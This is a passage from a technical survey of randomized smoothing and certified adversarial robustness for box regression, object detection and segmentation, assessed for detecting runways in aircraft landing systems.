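The eight bounds hold at the same time, so the worst of the 16 boxes gives a valid guarantee. This guarantee tends to be pessimistic because each bound is calculated for an attacker who uses the whole budget ε to move one edge. To produce the worst box, a single change to the image would have to push all four edges to their limits at once.

How pessimistic this is depends on the detector. Suppose each edge responds linearly to the image, and the four edges respond to changes in four perpendicular directions. The attacker must then divide the budget among the edges, and the calculated worst IoU is about 0.78 instead of 0.61 for the 40-by-20 box, and 0.31 instead of 0.02 for the 12-by-6 box. If one direction of change pushes all four edges inwards, the figures of 0.61 and 0.02 are exact. The percentiles of the separate edges are the same in both cases because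 they don't measure which edges move together.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately can also produce a box that the detector never output. Suppose the detector places the left and right edges at columns 100 and 140 in a third of the noisy copies, at 150 and 400 in another third, and at 200 and 240 in the rest. The medians are 150 and 240, which match none of the three boxes.

One remedy is to ask a single yes/no question about the whole output. *TrajRS* (2026) does this for networks that predict where a pedestrian will walk, by certifying that the predicted path stays within a safety distance of the true one. This requires the true path, so it suits tests on recorded data but not live use. For a runway box, the question could be whether a noisy box has an IoU of at least 0.68 with the median box from the clean image. If the edges of the 40-by-20 box scatter independently, a rough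 calculation suggests that about 92.5% of the noisy boxes pass. At least half would then still pass after an attack. However, the system has to return a single box, and this doesn't guarantee that the returned box would pass.

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, show how to pick that one box and bound its movement. They measure the distance between two boxes as 1 − IoU, and look for the smallest "ball" in this distance that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. The smoothed output is the centre of that ball. Let R be a distance such that, after any permitted attack, more than half of the outputs still lie within R of the old centre. To find it, one takes the radius that contains a share Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs on the clean image, plus a margin for sampling. The new centre is then at most 2R from the old one:

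1. After the attack, the ball of radius R around the old centre contains more than half of the outputs. The smallest ball around the new centre contains at least half. The two must therefore have at least one output in common.
2. The new ball has a radius of at most R, because it is the smallest that contains half of the outputs and the ball around the old centre already does so.
3. The shared output is within R of both centres, so by the triangle inequality the centres are at most 2R apart.

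This proof needs only a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so it also applies to outputs such as images. Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein return the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the guarantee to 3R.

They tested this on a face detector, using 5,000 noisy copies of each photograph to find the box and 10,000 more to certify it, with a failure probability of 1%. For attacks of norm 0.1 to 0.5 and noise half the size of the attack, the median guaranteed IoU over 50 photographs was always at least 0.8. Across their experiments, smoothing and certifying took one to three minutes per example on one graphics card.

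Bounding the coordinates jointly does not always give a tighter guarantee, though. In the 40-by-20 example, R is about 0.32, so the 2R version guarantees an IoU of about 0.36, and the 3R version guarantees almost nothing. Bounding each edge separately, though pessimistic, guarantees 0.61. Center smoothing works best when the noisy boxes overlap almost completely. They presumably did for faces that fill much of a photograph, but a small, distant runway is a much harder case.

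### Making averages safer

Averages have some advantages over medians, such as a smoother response to the image, and several methods try to keep these advantages while limiting the effect of outliers.

The simplest is to specify an acceptable range for the output and ask how large an attack can be before outputs leave it too often. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, define a network as certifiably robust if, under every change within the radius, each output is acceptable with at least a probability P that the user chooses. For a single run on one noisy copy, the radius is

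ε = σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(P)),

where pA is the share of acceptable outputs on the clean image. With several outputs, the smallest of their radii applies. If 99% of the noisy copies put an edge within the accepted range, then at σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.37 for P = 80%. For P = 50% it is 0.58, the same as for a yes/no classifier.

This formula works for any network, but at P = 80%, a system using it can get an unacceptable answer up to 20% of the time. Averaging the outputs of many copies should help, but a single extreme output can move the average out of the accepted range. Rekavandi and colleagues therefore assume known limits on the output. One of their results also assumes a very large number of copies and well-centred acceptable outputs. Another works for any number of copies but requires a wider accepted range for the average than for the individual outputs.

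The limits on the output help very little when they are far apart. For example, an edge might be at column 500 in a 1,000-pixel-wide image, with an accepted range of 5 pixels either way for individual outputs and 15 for the average. In the worst case, the average leaves its range once about 2% of the copies give wildly wrong answers, while a median can withstand almost half. In the paper's test, on finding a camera's position from photographs, averaging reduced the errors but gave smaller certified radii than the unsmoothed network. The paper attributes this mainly to the wide limits on the output.

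Miri Rekavandi and colleagues then proposed trimming. Their method sorts the n outputs, discards a share t from each end and averages the rest. (They call this share α, the symbol used here for the failure probability.) With t = 0 this is the plain average, and as t approaches one half it becomes the median. In the worst case all the unacceptable outputs are on one side, and the trimmed average is still safe if there are at most tn of them. If each output is acceptable with probability at least q, the trimmed average is therefore acceptable with probability at least

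Σ C(n, k) · (1 − q)ᵏ · qⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to tn (rounded).

For 50 copies with q = 0.9, this probability is 0.5% without trimming, because all 50 outputs have to be acceptable. It rises to 94% with t = 0.15 and 99% with t = 0.2. The certified radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(q*)), where q* is the lowest q for which the sum reaches P. With pA = 0.99, σ = 0.25 and a target of P = 99%, a single noisy run has a radius of zero. Trimming with 50 copies and t = 0.2 raises the radius to 0.26, and 2,000 copies with t = 0.49 raise it to 0.56.

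The method requires an accepted range without gaps, but the output itself can be unbounded. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested it on three outdoor scenes with images of 480×854 pixels, accepting position errors of 1 m or 5 m. Smoothing consistently reduced the certified median error compared with the unsmoothed network. However, they estimated pA from 100 copies at 75% confidence, far below the 99.999% that Chiang and colleagues used for each bound. Some images with poor lighting or obstructions had no positive radius.

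*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* criticises both methods for centring the accepted range on the base network's output, when the system uses the smoothed output. It seems possible to fix this by setting the centre with one batch of noisy copies and estimating pA with a fresh batch. The paper's other criticism, that sorting outputs into acceptable and unacceptable discards information, is harder to answer. For an edge whose position has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, a certificate at ε/σ = 1.44 requires a range that contains 92.5% of the outputs, or 3.6 pixels on each side. Percentile smoothing treats the two sides separately and guarantees 2.9 pixels.

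The paper's own method returns to the plain average but also uses the variance of the outputs, C. If T is the largest acceptable movement of the average, the certified radius is

R = σ√(ln(1 + T²/C)).

Equivalently, an attack of norm 0.36 can move the average of the 2-pixel edge by at most 5.3 pixels, compared with 425 when only the average and the image width are known. Another version of the bound also uses the gradient, which is how steeply the smoothed output changes with the image. For an edge that responds linearly, this lowers the bound to 2.9 pixels, the same as for the median.

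In the paper's experiments, the new method certified clearly larger radii than trimming. On 100 face photographs, with an accepted error of 6 years in the estimated age, the average radius was 2.15 for the new method and 0.82 for trimming, which certified nothing on 59 of the photographs. On rotated handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10°, the averages were 0.21 and 0.12. Both methods ran at a success probability of 90%. But the new method's confidence intervals become exact only as the number of copies grows very large. In a check on 100 digits, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius twice, which the paper attributes to sampling error. For a safety case, the exact confidence level of the sorted-value method may matter more than a somewhat larger radius.

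### A test on predicting the paths of cars

Smoothing can also make a network more robust in practice without a certificate. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested plain averaging on networks that use a car's recent movements to predict where it will go. In their attacks, a driver misleads the network by making small, physically possible changes to the car's path.

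They used two networks, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, and two datasets: left turns in a driving simulator (L-GAP) and real traffic at German roundabouts (rounD). The smoothed prediction was the average over 20 noisy copies of the car's past path. They added noise either to the car's positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration, at levels matched to position errors of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths, with noise at the 0.25 m level:

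| Network and dataset | Noise added to | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | nothing | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| | positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| | controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, rounD | nothing | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | positions | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| | controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | nothing | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
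| | positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | nothing | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| | controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

In the best case, training and running Trajectron++ with noise on the controls reduced its error under the weakest attack by 90%, but tripled its error without an attack. The same network gained negligible benefit on L-GAP. The conclusion by Schumann and colleagues that smoothing consistently improves robustness holds only for well-chosen settings. Noise on the positions made ADAPT's predictions on rounD worse at every attack strength. Without noise in training, the strongest control noise more than doubled the error of Trajectron++ on rounD under the weakest attack, from 5.0 to 10.6 m.

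*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) had already applied smoothing to trajectory prediction, with certified bounds for both averages and medians, although Schumann and colleagues describe it as new to that field. They computed no bounds and left them for future work. Their 20 copies take little compute, but are far too few for a percentile certificate at ε/σ = 1.44, because even the largest of 20 outputs reaches the true 92.5th percentile only 79% of the time.

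## Certifying a whole list of detections

A percentile bound requires a number that exists on every noisy copy of the image. A detector returns a list of boxes, and noise changes both the length and the order of that list. The third box may be a runway on one copy and a taxiway on another, and some copies may have only two boxes. Percentiles of the third box's left edge would then combine values from different objects and wouldn't describe any single object.

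Chiang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every possible box a fixed place in a row of numbers, then taking the median and percentile bounds of each number separately. The percentile lemma holds for any way of turning a noisy image into this row, so the base detector and its non-maximum suppression can stay unchanged.

### From a list to a row of numbers

Each noisy copy goes through the same steps:

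1. A denoiser removes most of the noise.
2. The base detector finds the boxes. Each has four coordinates and a label, which counts as a fifth coordinate.
3. The boxes go into bins, according to their label, their location or both. For location, a grid of 3×3 cells divides the image, and the centre of a box decides its cell.
4. Within each bin, the boxes are put in order of objectness score or of location. Ordering by location works mainly from left to right, because horizontal position seemed to tell objects apart better than vertical position.
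5. Infinite values fill the unused places, so that every copy gives a row of the same length.

The smoothed detector reports a box wherever the medians are finite. A label is certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal.

Bins and sorting rules place each box using only the copy it came from. Matching boxes between copies by how much they overlap would require a reference list of boxes from the same image, and an attacker who changes the image could change that list too. The procedure could then differ between the clean and the attacked image, but the lemma applies only when it is the same for both.

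### One lost box among three

Suppose an image 1,000 pixels wide shows an aircraft with its left edge at column 100 and two runways with left edges at columns 450 and 800. The base detector finds both runways in exactly the same place on every noisy copy, but finds the aircraft on only 60% of them. Without bins, ordering from left to right gives these left edges:

| Place in the row | Aircraft found (60% of copies) | Aircraft missed (40%) | Median | Bounds at ε/σ = 1.44 |
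|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 450 | 100 | 100 to 450 |
| Second | 450 | 800 | 450 | 450 to 800 |
| Third | 800 | ∞ | 800 | 800 to ∞ |

The medians are correct, but no box gets a useful certificate. The bounds do not rule out an attack that moves the first runway's box by 350 pixels and makes the second box vanish, even though the detector consistently found both runways.

Binning by label fixes this. The aircraft has its own bin, with bounds of 100 to ∞, and the runways' left edges get bounds of exactly 450 and 800. The 3×3 grid works equally well here because the three boxes are in different columns.

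Ordering by score usually puts a faint aircraft last, where missing it doesn't affect the others. But two runways can swap places from one copy to the next. If the first scores higher on 70% of the copies and the second on 30%, both get bounds of 450 to 800.

With 2,000 copies, the upper bound is roughly the 1,900th sorted value, so it is finite only if the box appears on about 95% of the copies. A box that appears on fewer than about 5% gets an infinite lower bound, which certifies that its place stays empty. A box that appears on a share between these two can spoil the certificates of the boxes that follow it in the same bin.

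### Counting boxes that might vanish or appear

A detection is certifiably correct if its label is certified and the worst box within its bounds still has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. Certified recall and precision are then

certified recall = certifiably correct detections / real objects,

certified precision = certifiably correct detections / the largest possible number of detections.

The "largest possible number" covers every image change within the certified radius. It is the number of places with a finite lower bound, since an attacker might be able to fill any of them. (Chiang and colleagues call these entries "certifiably non-empty", but an upper limit has to include all the places that *could* be filled. Only this reading fits their remark that the number grows with ε.)

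A box that might disappear has an infinite upper bound, so it never counts as certifiably correct, but it still counts as a possible detection. This lowers both certified recall and certified precision. In the example with label bins, two of the three real objects are certifiably correct and three detections are possible, so both are 2/3.

Now suppose the "aircraft" is a speck of cloud. Recall rises to 2/2 and precision stays at 2/3. If the detector reports the speck on only 20% of the copies, its median is infinite and the smoothed detector does not report it. But the lower bound is still finite, so the speck counts as a box that an attacker might create.

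To get certified AP, Chiang and colleagues calculate these two measures at five objectness thresholds and add up the area under the resulting steps. The total is a lower bound on the area under the full curve.

### The results on everyday photographs

They tested the method on all 5,000 test images of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 labels. The main base detector was YOLOv3, which they did not retrain. They used the same settings as in the examples above, with σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per image.

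Smoothing alone reduced AP from 48.66% to 31.93%, with no attack. Certified AP was 4.21%. With the best settings, the five thresholds gave:

| Objectness threshold | Precision | Recall | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 91.9% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 11.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 13.3% |
| 0.4 | 81.7% | 29.2% | 21.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.2 | 71.9% | 34.2% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
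| 0.1 | 60.3% | 37.9% | 10.1% | 14.7% |

The certified AP understates how good the certificates are. At a threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector finds only a fifth of the objects, but more than half of those it finds are certifiably correct. Dividing the columns also shows that an attacker could raise the number of boxes at this threshold by at most about 70%.

The five thresholds are also coarse. The first step contributes 3.4 of the 4.2 percentage points (0.297 × 0.114) because it applies the certified precision at 0.8 to every detection with higher confidence. Adding thresholds above 0.8 would probably raise certified AP, though based on this table it could not be much above 12%.

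The choice of bins and order makes a large difference. Each cell below gives AP followed by certified AP:

| Bins | Ordered by score | Ordered by location | Ordered by location, no denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.60% / 1.24% | 21.51% / 1.24% | 5.85% / 0.14% |
| Label | 25.27% / 2.67% | 29.75% / 3.32% | 8.58% / 0.32% |
| Location | 27.48% / 3.23% | 28.90% / 2.67% | 8.03% / 0.32% |
| Location and label | 30.32% / 3.97% | 32.04% / 4.18% | 9.49% / 0.44% |

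Using bins more than triples certified AP, and removing the denoiser lowers AP by about 20 points on average. The best combination has the same settings as the headline result, but its figures differ slightly (32.04% and 4.18% instead of 31.93% and 4.21%).

The gap in certified AP seems to come from how AP was calculated. As the threshold drops from 0.2 to 0.1, certified recall falls from 15.0% to 14.7%, and the calculation apparently subtracts the corresponding area. Without these subtractions, the four certified figures for location order (with the denoiser) are 1.45%, 3.45%, 2.85% and 4.21%. Location order then leads slightly even without bins, but still does worse when detections are binned by location only.

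Certified recall can fall because of the problem in the three-box example. A lower threshold admits more weak boxes, and ordering by location mixes them with the strong ones, whereas ordering by score puts them at the end. With both kinds of bins and score order, certified recall keeps rising as the threshold falls and reaches 16.0% at a threshold of 0.1, the highest in the experiment. Ordering by score may therefore be the better choice if the main concern is not to miss a runway, despite its lower certified AP.

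Changing the detector made things worse. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN first propose regions of the image and then classify them:

| Base detector | AP before smoothing | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Chiang and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. They had chosen the bins and the order using YOLOv3, which may have favoured that detector. Either way, a detector's AP on clean images is a poor guide to how easy it will be to certify.

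They also varied the certified radius, using only the first 500 images and a threshold of 0.8:

| ε | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (ordinary precision and recall) | 89.3% | 16.1% |
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Precision falls much faster than recall because the number of possible boxes grows. At ε = 0.50, the calculated number of possible boxes is 2.4 times the number reported without an attack.

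These 500 images are not quite typical, since recall without an attack is 16.1% on them and 20.9% on the full set. An earlier version of the whole evaluation used only these images, and a reviewer of the paper by Chiang and colleagues objected that the differences between sorting methods were smaller than the sampling error. The final comparisons use all 5,000 images. Another reviewer considered the certification rates too low for practical use, and Chiang and colleagues also write that certified AP is still far below what real applications require.

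### How much the failed attack proves

Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector to compare its certified figures with the damage an attacker can actually do. They used Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which tries to make a detector mislabel objects. The attack took 20 steps and estimated the direction of each from five noisy copies of the image. It reduced recall by only 1.1%, so they conclude that the certified bound is probably quite loose.

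However, a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. At a threshold of 0.8, the certificate allows recall to fall from 20.9% to 11.4%. The true worst case could be anywhere between the small drop that DAG caused and this larger one, and there are several reasons to think DAG was far from the best attack.

One limitation of the attack is that it averages gradients over only a few noisy copies. Suppose the random part of one copy's gradient is ten times as long as the part all copies share. Averaging five copies leaves the random part more than four times as long as the shared part, while averaging 2,000 would reduce it to about a fifth as long. The errors partly average out over twenty steps, but the attacker still estimates the smoothed detector's behavior much less accurately than the defender does.

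The attack may also have had the wrong target, because DAG tries to change labels, and an attacker might do better by pushing the score of a borderline box below the threshold. This matters even more for runways, because a detector with only one label has no wrong label to switch to. Presumably for this reason, Lébé and colleagues report no DAG result for their LARD runway detectors.

They also gave DAG 100 steps, enough to use up the permitted change, and attacked ordinary detectors, which are easier to fool than smoothed ones. On road scenes from the KITTI dataset, at a norm of 1.0, DAG cut an ordinary detector's AP from 79.8% to 20.9%. Chiang and colleagues give no result for their 20-step attack on the unsmoothed YOLOv3, so it is hard to tell how much of the resistance came from smoothing. One reviewer had asked for the success rate of a powerful attack, ideally one designed for this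 defence.

In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothed classifiers against attacks that can only query the network. They found a major mismatch between the settings that give high certified robustness and those that stop such attacks while preserving accuracy. This suggests that a detector's resistance to one attack at one noise level is a poor measure of how tight its certificate is.

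The bound is probably loose, and the best evidence is how the method calculates it. In the three-box example, two perfectly stable runways can lose their certificates because of an unreliable aircraft, whether or not any attacker could affect the runways. The method also bounds each edge of each box as if an attacker could use the full budget on that edge alone. The DAG result is consistent with a loose bound but adds little evidence for it.

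### Certified detectors since 2020

Nobody seems to have published another smoothed detector that certifies a whole list of boxes from a single image. The review by Lébé and colleagues lists only the 2020 median method under smoothing. The face detector that Kumar and Goldstein smoothed in 2021 returns one box per photograph, which avoids the ordering problem. If the detector returns no box, they count the overlap as zero.

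*ObjectSeeker* (2022), another certified detector, uses masks instead of noise to certify recall against an attacker who hides an object by placing a patch anywhere over it. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses disappearing objects by estimating the range of the network's outputs under random image changes, then formally verifying non-maximum suppression within that range. This deals directly with the step that makes the length of the list unpredictable, but a range estimated from random changes gives a weaker guarantee than one that covers every change within a radius.

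### One runway, parallel runways and other aircraft

With a single runway, the ordering problem almost disappears because the system can keep only the highest-scoring runway box from each noisy copy. That leaves four coordinates and no need for bins. With the settings above, certifying the box requires the runway to be the top box on about 95% of the copies. To certify that no runway is in view, false detections must appear on fewer than about 5% of them.

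Many approach images fit this description. According to Lébé and colleagues, LARD images usually contain one or a few very small runways. Single runways are also more common than multiple runways in the 10,256 simulated approach images that *BARS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides for runway segmentation.

Even one runway can produce several boxes. Chen and colleagues label the runway, its threshold marking and its aiming marking, and count the two painted strips of the aiming marking as separate objects. A detector trained on these labels could return four boxes for one runway. Grouping the boxes by label would separate all but the two strips, which are often small. If noise hides the left strip in some copies of the image, the right strip takes its place.

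Parallel runways have the same label, so label bins don't separate them. They are also nearly level in the image, so ordering them by height is unstable. Ordering them from left to right is stable, but if the detector finds the left runway on only 80% of the noisy copies, the right one loses its certificate even if the detector finds it on all of them.

The grid separates the runways only when their centres are in different cells. For the LARD 2.0 camera from the first section, with the aircraft lined up with one runway and a second one 300 m to the right, camera geometry puts both box centres in the middle cell until the aircraft is about 1 km from the threshold. The second centre then crosses into the next cell. While it is near the boundary, it falls in one cell on some noisy copies and in the other on the rest, so the box cannot be certified in either cell. If noise scatters the centre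 with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, this lasts about 45 m, or two-thirds of a second at 70 m/s.

A landing system could do better by using its GPS position and an airport map to predict roughly where each runway should be in the image, then assigning each box to the nearest predicted runway. The lemma allows this because the prediction doesn't depend on the image. The guarantee would then also depend on the GPS position, which an attacker might try to falsify separately.

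Other aircraft are harder because their positions are less predictable and they can pass one another in the image. Missing one aircraft also shifts those to its right into earlier places in the list. Suppose three aircraft share a bin, and the detector finds each of them independently on 97% of the copies. The first place contains the leftmost aircraft on 97% of the copies, but the second contains the middle one on only 94% (0.97²) and the third contains the rightmost on only 91% (0.97³). If a certificate requires about 95%, only the leftmost aircraft gets one, although the detector finds all three equally often.

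### Labelling every pixel instead

Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a label, such as "runway" or "grass", instead of drawing boxes. The pixel at row 500 and column 300 stays in the same place in the output for every noisy copy, so the outputs don't need sorting. Certification is difficult because there are so many labels to certify, one for each pixel.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) first considers two simple approaches, both of which fail. The first treats the entire label map as one answer, but a single unstable pixel can change that answer on every noisy copy. The second certifies each pixel separately and takes the smallest radius, but one bad pixel reduces the radius for the whole image to almost nothing.

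Their method, SegCertify, leaves the bad pixels out:

1. As in CERTIFY, guess each pixel's label from a few noisy copies (10 in their image tests) and count the votes for it on a larger, fresh set.
2. Test whether the true share of votes for each guess is above a fixed threshold τ, such as 0.75.
3. Correct for the number of tests, label the pixels that pass and abstain on the rest.

Every labelled pixel gets the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ). At σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and 0.41 for τ = 0.95.

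The correction is needed because a 1024×2048-pixel image requires 2.1 million tests, one per pixel. If each test had a 0.1% chance of a false pass, about 2,000 pixels could be falsely certified. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure probability by the number of tests, which leaves 0.001/2,097,152, or about 5 in 10 billion, for each pixel. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, the number of votes a pixel needs to pass works out to 98 instead of 89.

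The Holm correction is less strict but gives the same overall guarantee. It tests the clearest pixels first and divides the failure probability by the number of pixels that have not yet passed, so each pass makes the next test less strict. Once about 77% of the pixels have passed with at least 98 votes, those with 97 can pass too.

Even a unanimous vote can be too little evidence to certify a pixel. If the pixel's true share is only 0.95, all 100 copies will still agree with probability 0.6%, far above the corrected limit. By the same calculation, certifying any pixel at τ = 0.95 takes at least 419 copies. Fischer and colleagues used 500. With 300 copies, their results collapsed once τ rose above 0.92, which fits this calculation.

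The problem is milder for box certificates. Nine grid cells and 80 COCO labels make 720 bins, and certifying the largest possible number of boxes requires at least one bound per bin. At 99.999% confidence per bound, the chance that any of these 720 bounds fails is at most about 0.7%. A runway detector with one label would need far fewer bounds.

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, with a network trained on noisy images. The mean IoU (mIoU) in the table averages the overlap over all labels. The last row uses 500 copies and τ = 0.95, and the other smoothed rows use 100 copies and τ = 0.75.

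| Scale of the image in the network | σ | Certified radius | Correct pixels | mIoU | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary network | none | none | 97% | 0.81 | 0% |
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.54 | 6% |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% |
| Quarter | 0.25 | 0.41 | 83% | 0.42 | 11% |

Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which is why the half-scale results are so much better at σ = 0.50. In the last row, 83% of the pixels are still correct, at the same noise level as the COCO detection test and a slightly larger radius. But large areas of road, building and sky dominate the pixel count, and the mIoU is only about half that of the ordinary network at full scale, so this result doesn't mean that segmentation is twenty times easier to certify than detection.

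For landing, a certified map of pixels could give a safe crop. Under the theorem as printed, an attack within the radius leaves the output at every labelled pixel unchanged. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that the label keeps more than half of the votes. Its share could still fall below τ, and the method would then abstain. An attacker might therefore turn certified runway pixels into abstentions, but not into certified grass. A crop around every pixel not labelled as background would still include all the certified runway pixels, although one stray abstention in a corner of the image could make the crop much larger.

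Small runways are the main difficulty, because the method abstains mostly where different labels meet and most of a small object's pixels are near its edge. If we treat runways as rectangles, abstaining on a 2-pixel-wide band just inside the edge leaves 72% of the pixels in a 40-by-20-pixel runway, but only 32% in the 7-by-16-pixel runway at 6,000 m.

Later methods try to reduce the abstentions. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) certifies a coarser label where the exact one is unstable. A pixel that alternates between "runway" and "taxiway" might then still count as "paved surface". Another method, LocalizedLP, uses the fact that a pixel's label depends mainly on the area around it. It takes 153,600 noisy copies and about 20 minutes per image, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena,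 Friedrich and colleagues, 2025).

Kumar and Goldstein criticise pixel-by-pixel certificates because uncertainty builds up over a large image and often leaves ambiguous pixels. Center smoothing instead certifies the overall overlap between the clean and attacked segmentations. It could also certify a list of boxes by treating them as one set of pixels, which would remove the need for bins or sorting. But the overlap can stay high even when a small object is lost. If one runway covers 143 by 89 pixels and another covers 7 by 16, losing the smaller one leaves an IoU of 0.99.

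## What the noise does to small, distant runways and aircraft

At the settings used so far, a box gets a certificate only if the base detector finds it on about 95% of the noisy copies. The examples assumed detection rates that high, but they are hard to reach for a runway 7 pixels wide under noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the full brightness range. Using more copies doesn't help. If the detector finds the runway on 60% of 2,000 copies, running it on 100,000 copies only measures that rate more precisely.

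### Why ordinary networks fail on noisy images

A network trained on clean images performs very badly under noise of this strength. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 classifier without retraining it. The smoothed classifier got only 12% of unaltered images right, and 4% with a certified radius of 0.5.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* explains this by the fact that clean and noisy images hardly overlap. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost none of the noisy copies land near the original. For a LARD 2.0 frame at σ = 0.25, the calculated distance from the clean image is about 443 for practically every copy. The network was not trained on images like these, so its training did not ensure sensible predictions on them.

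### Remedies and their cost per pass

The simplest remedy is to train with noise. The training program adds fresh noise to each image every time it is used, at the level planned for smoothing, and keeps the correct answer the same. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, this raised the certified share at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 52%. Training with noise adds no computation to a forward pass, but each noise level needs its own trained network.

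To avoid retraining the classifier, Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of it. The certificate then applies to the denoiser and classifier together, with no change to the theorem. They trained denoisers towards two goals: reproducing the clean image as closely as possible, measured by squared error, and making the classifier give the same answer on the denoised image as on the clean one. With the best denoisers, they certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, or 31% when they trained the denoiser without access to the classifier it was meant to protect.

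A denoiser with few parameters can still be slow. DnCNN has about 0.56 million parameters, according to *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024), but it applies nearly all of them at every pixel. That comes to some 590 billion multiplications for a 1024×1024 image, while a ResNet-50 without a denoiser needs roughly 80 billion.

Diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove many different amounts of noise, make much better denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, ran an existing diffusion model once on each noisy copy, at the setting that matches σ, and passed the result to an existing classifier. This certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

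Training on many noise levels seems to be part of the reason. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes, accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 60% with a diffusion model trained only at that level and 72% with one trained on the full range of noise levels. It was just 16% with a model trained only at σ = 0.25, so a denoiser's training has to include the noise level at which it will be used.

The denoiser adds a lot of computation. It has 552 million parameters, and denoising and classifying each image took 1.5 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. It also works on images of only 256×256 pixels, a sixteenth of a LARD 2.0 frame. By comparison, Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 took about a thousandth of a second per pass on an older card (110 seconds for 100,000 passes).

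Light fine-tuning changes a small number of parameters in a trained network. The usual technique, LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. The correction can be added to the weights after training, so it adds no computation per pass. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used LoRA to adapt a classifier to denoised images, training 0.9 million of its 87 million parameters. At a radius of 2.0, this certified 39.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues' larger classifier. The diffusion model still has to run on every noisy copy.

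| Method on ImageNet | Correct without attack | Correct and certified at 0.5 | Added to each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12% | 4% | nothing |
| Custom-trained denoiser | 60% | 33% | a denoiser |
| Noise training | 70% | 52% | nothing |
| Diffusion denoiser | 83% | 71% | 552 million parameters |
| Diffusion denoiser and light fine-tuning | 81% | 72% | 552 million parameters |

The first three rows use the same ResNet-50, but the last two use larger classifiers trained on more data, so the jump isn't due to the denoiser alone. Carlini and colleagues repeated their test on CIFAR-10 with a classifier trained only on that dataset. It certified 56% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 63% for the larger one, and fine-tuning it on denoised images raised that to 64%.

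Fu and Wang dropped the denoiser and fine-tuned the classifier on noisy images, which would suit an aircraft much better. They report 61% on ImageNet, against 71% for the diffusion denoiser. The two figures are hard to compare because the table lists Fu and Wang's results by noise level but lists results from other papers by certified radius, matching them only by numerical value. The table also gives the 61% model an accuracy of 3.9% on clean images, which can't be right, since an image must be classified correctly to count as certified. The idea is sound, but the size of its gap to the diffusion denoiser is uncertain.

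None of these figures are for detectors. Chiang and colleagues used a denoiser and left YOLOv3 unchanged, so their results don't show what noise training would add. Noise training would be the obvious first thing to try for a runway detector, because LARD supplies the training images and each pass takes no more compute than before.

### How faint is too faint?

Better training can't recover an object that the noise has buried. Suppose an object covers m pixels, and each differs from its background by c in brightness. An ideal detector that knows the object's shape adds up the differences over those pixels. The object contributes c·m to the sum, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of σ√m. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

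c√m/σ

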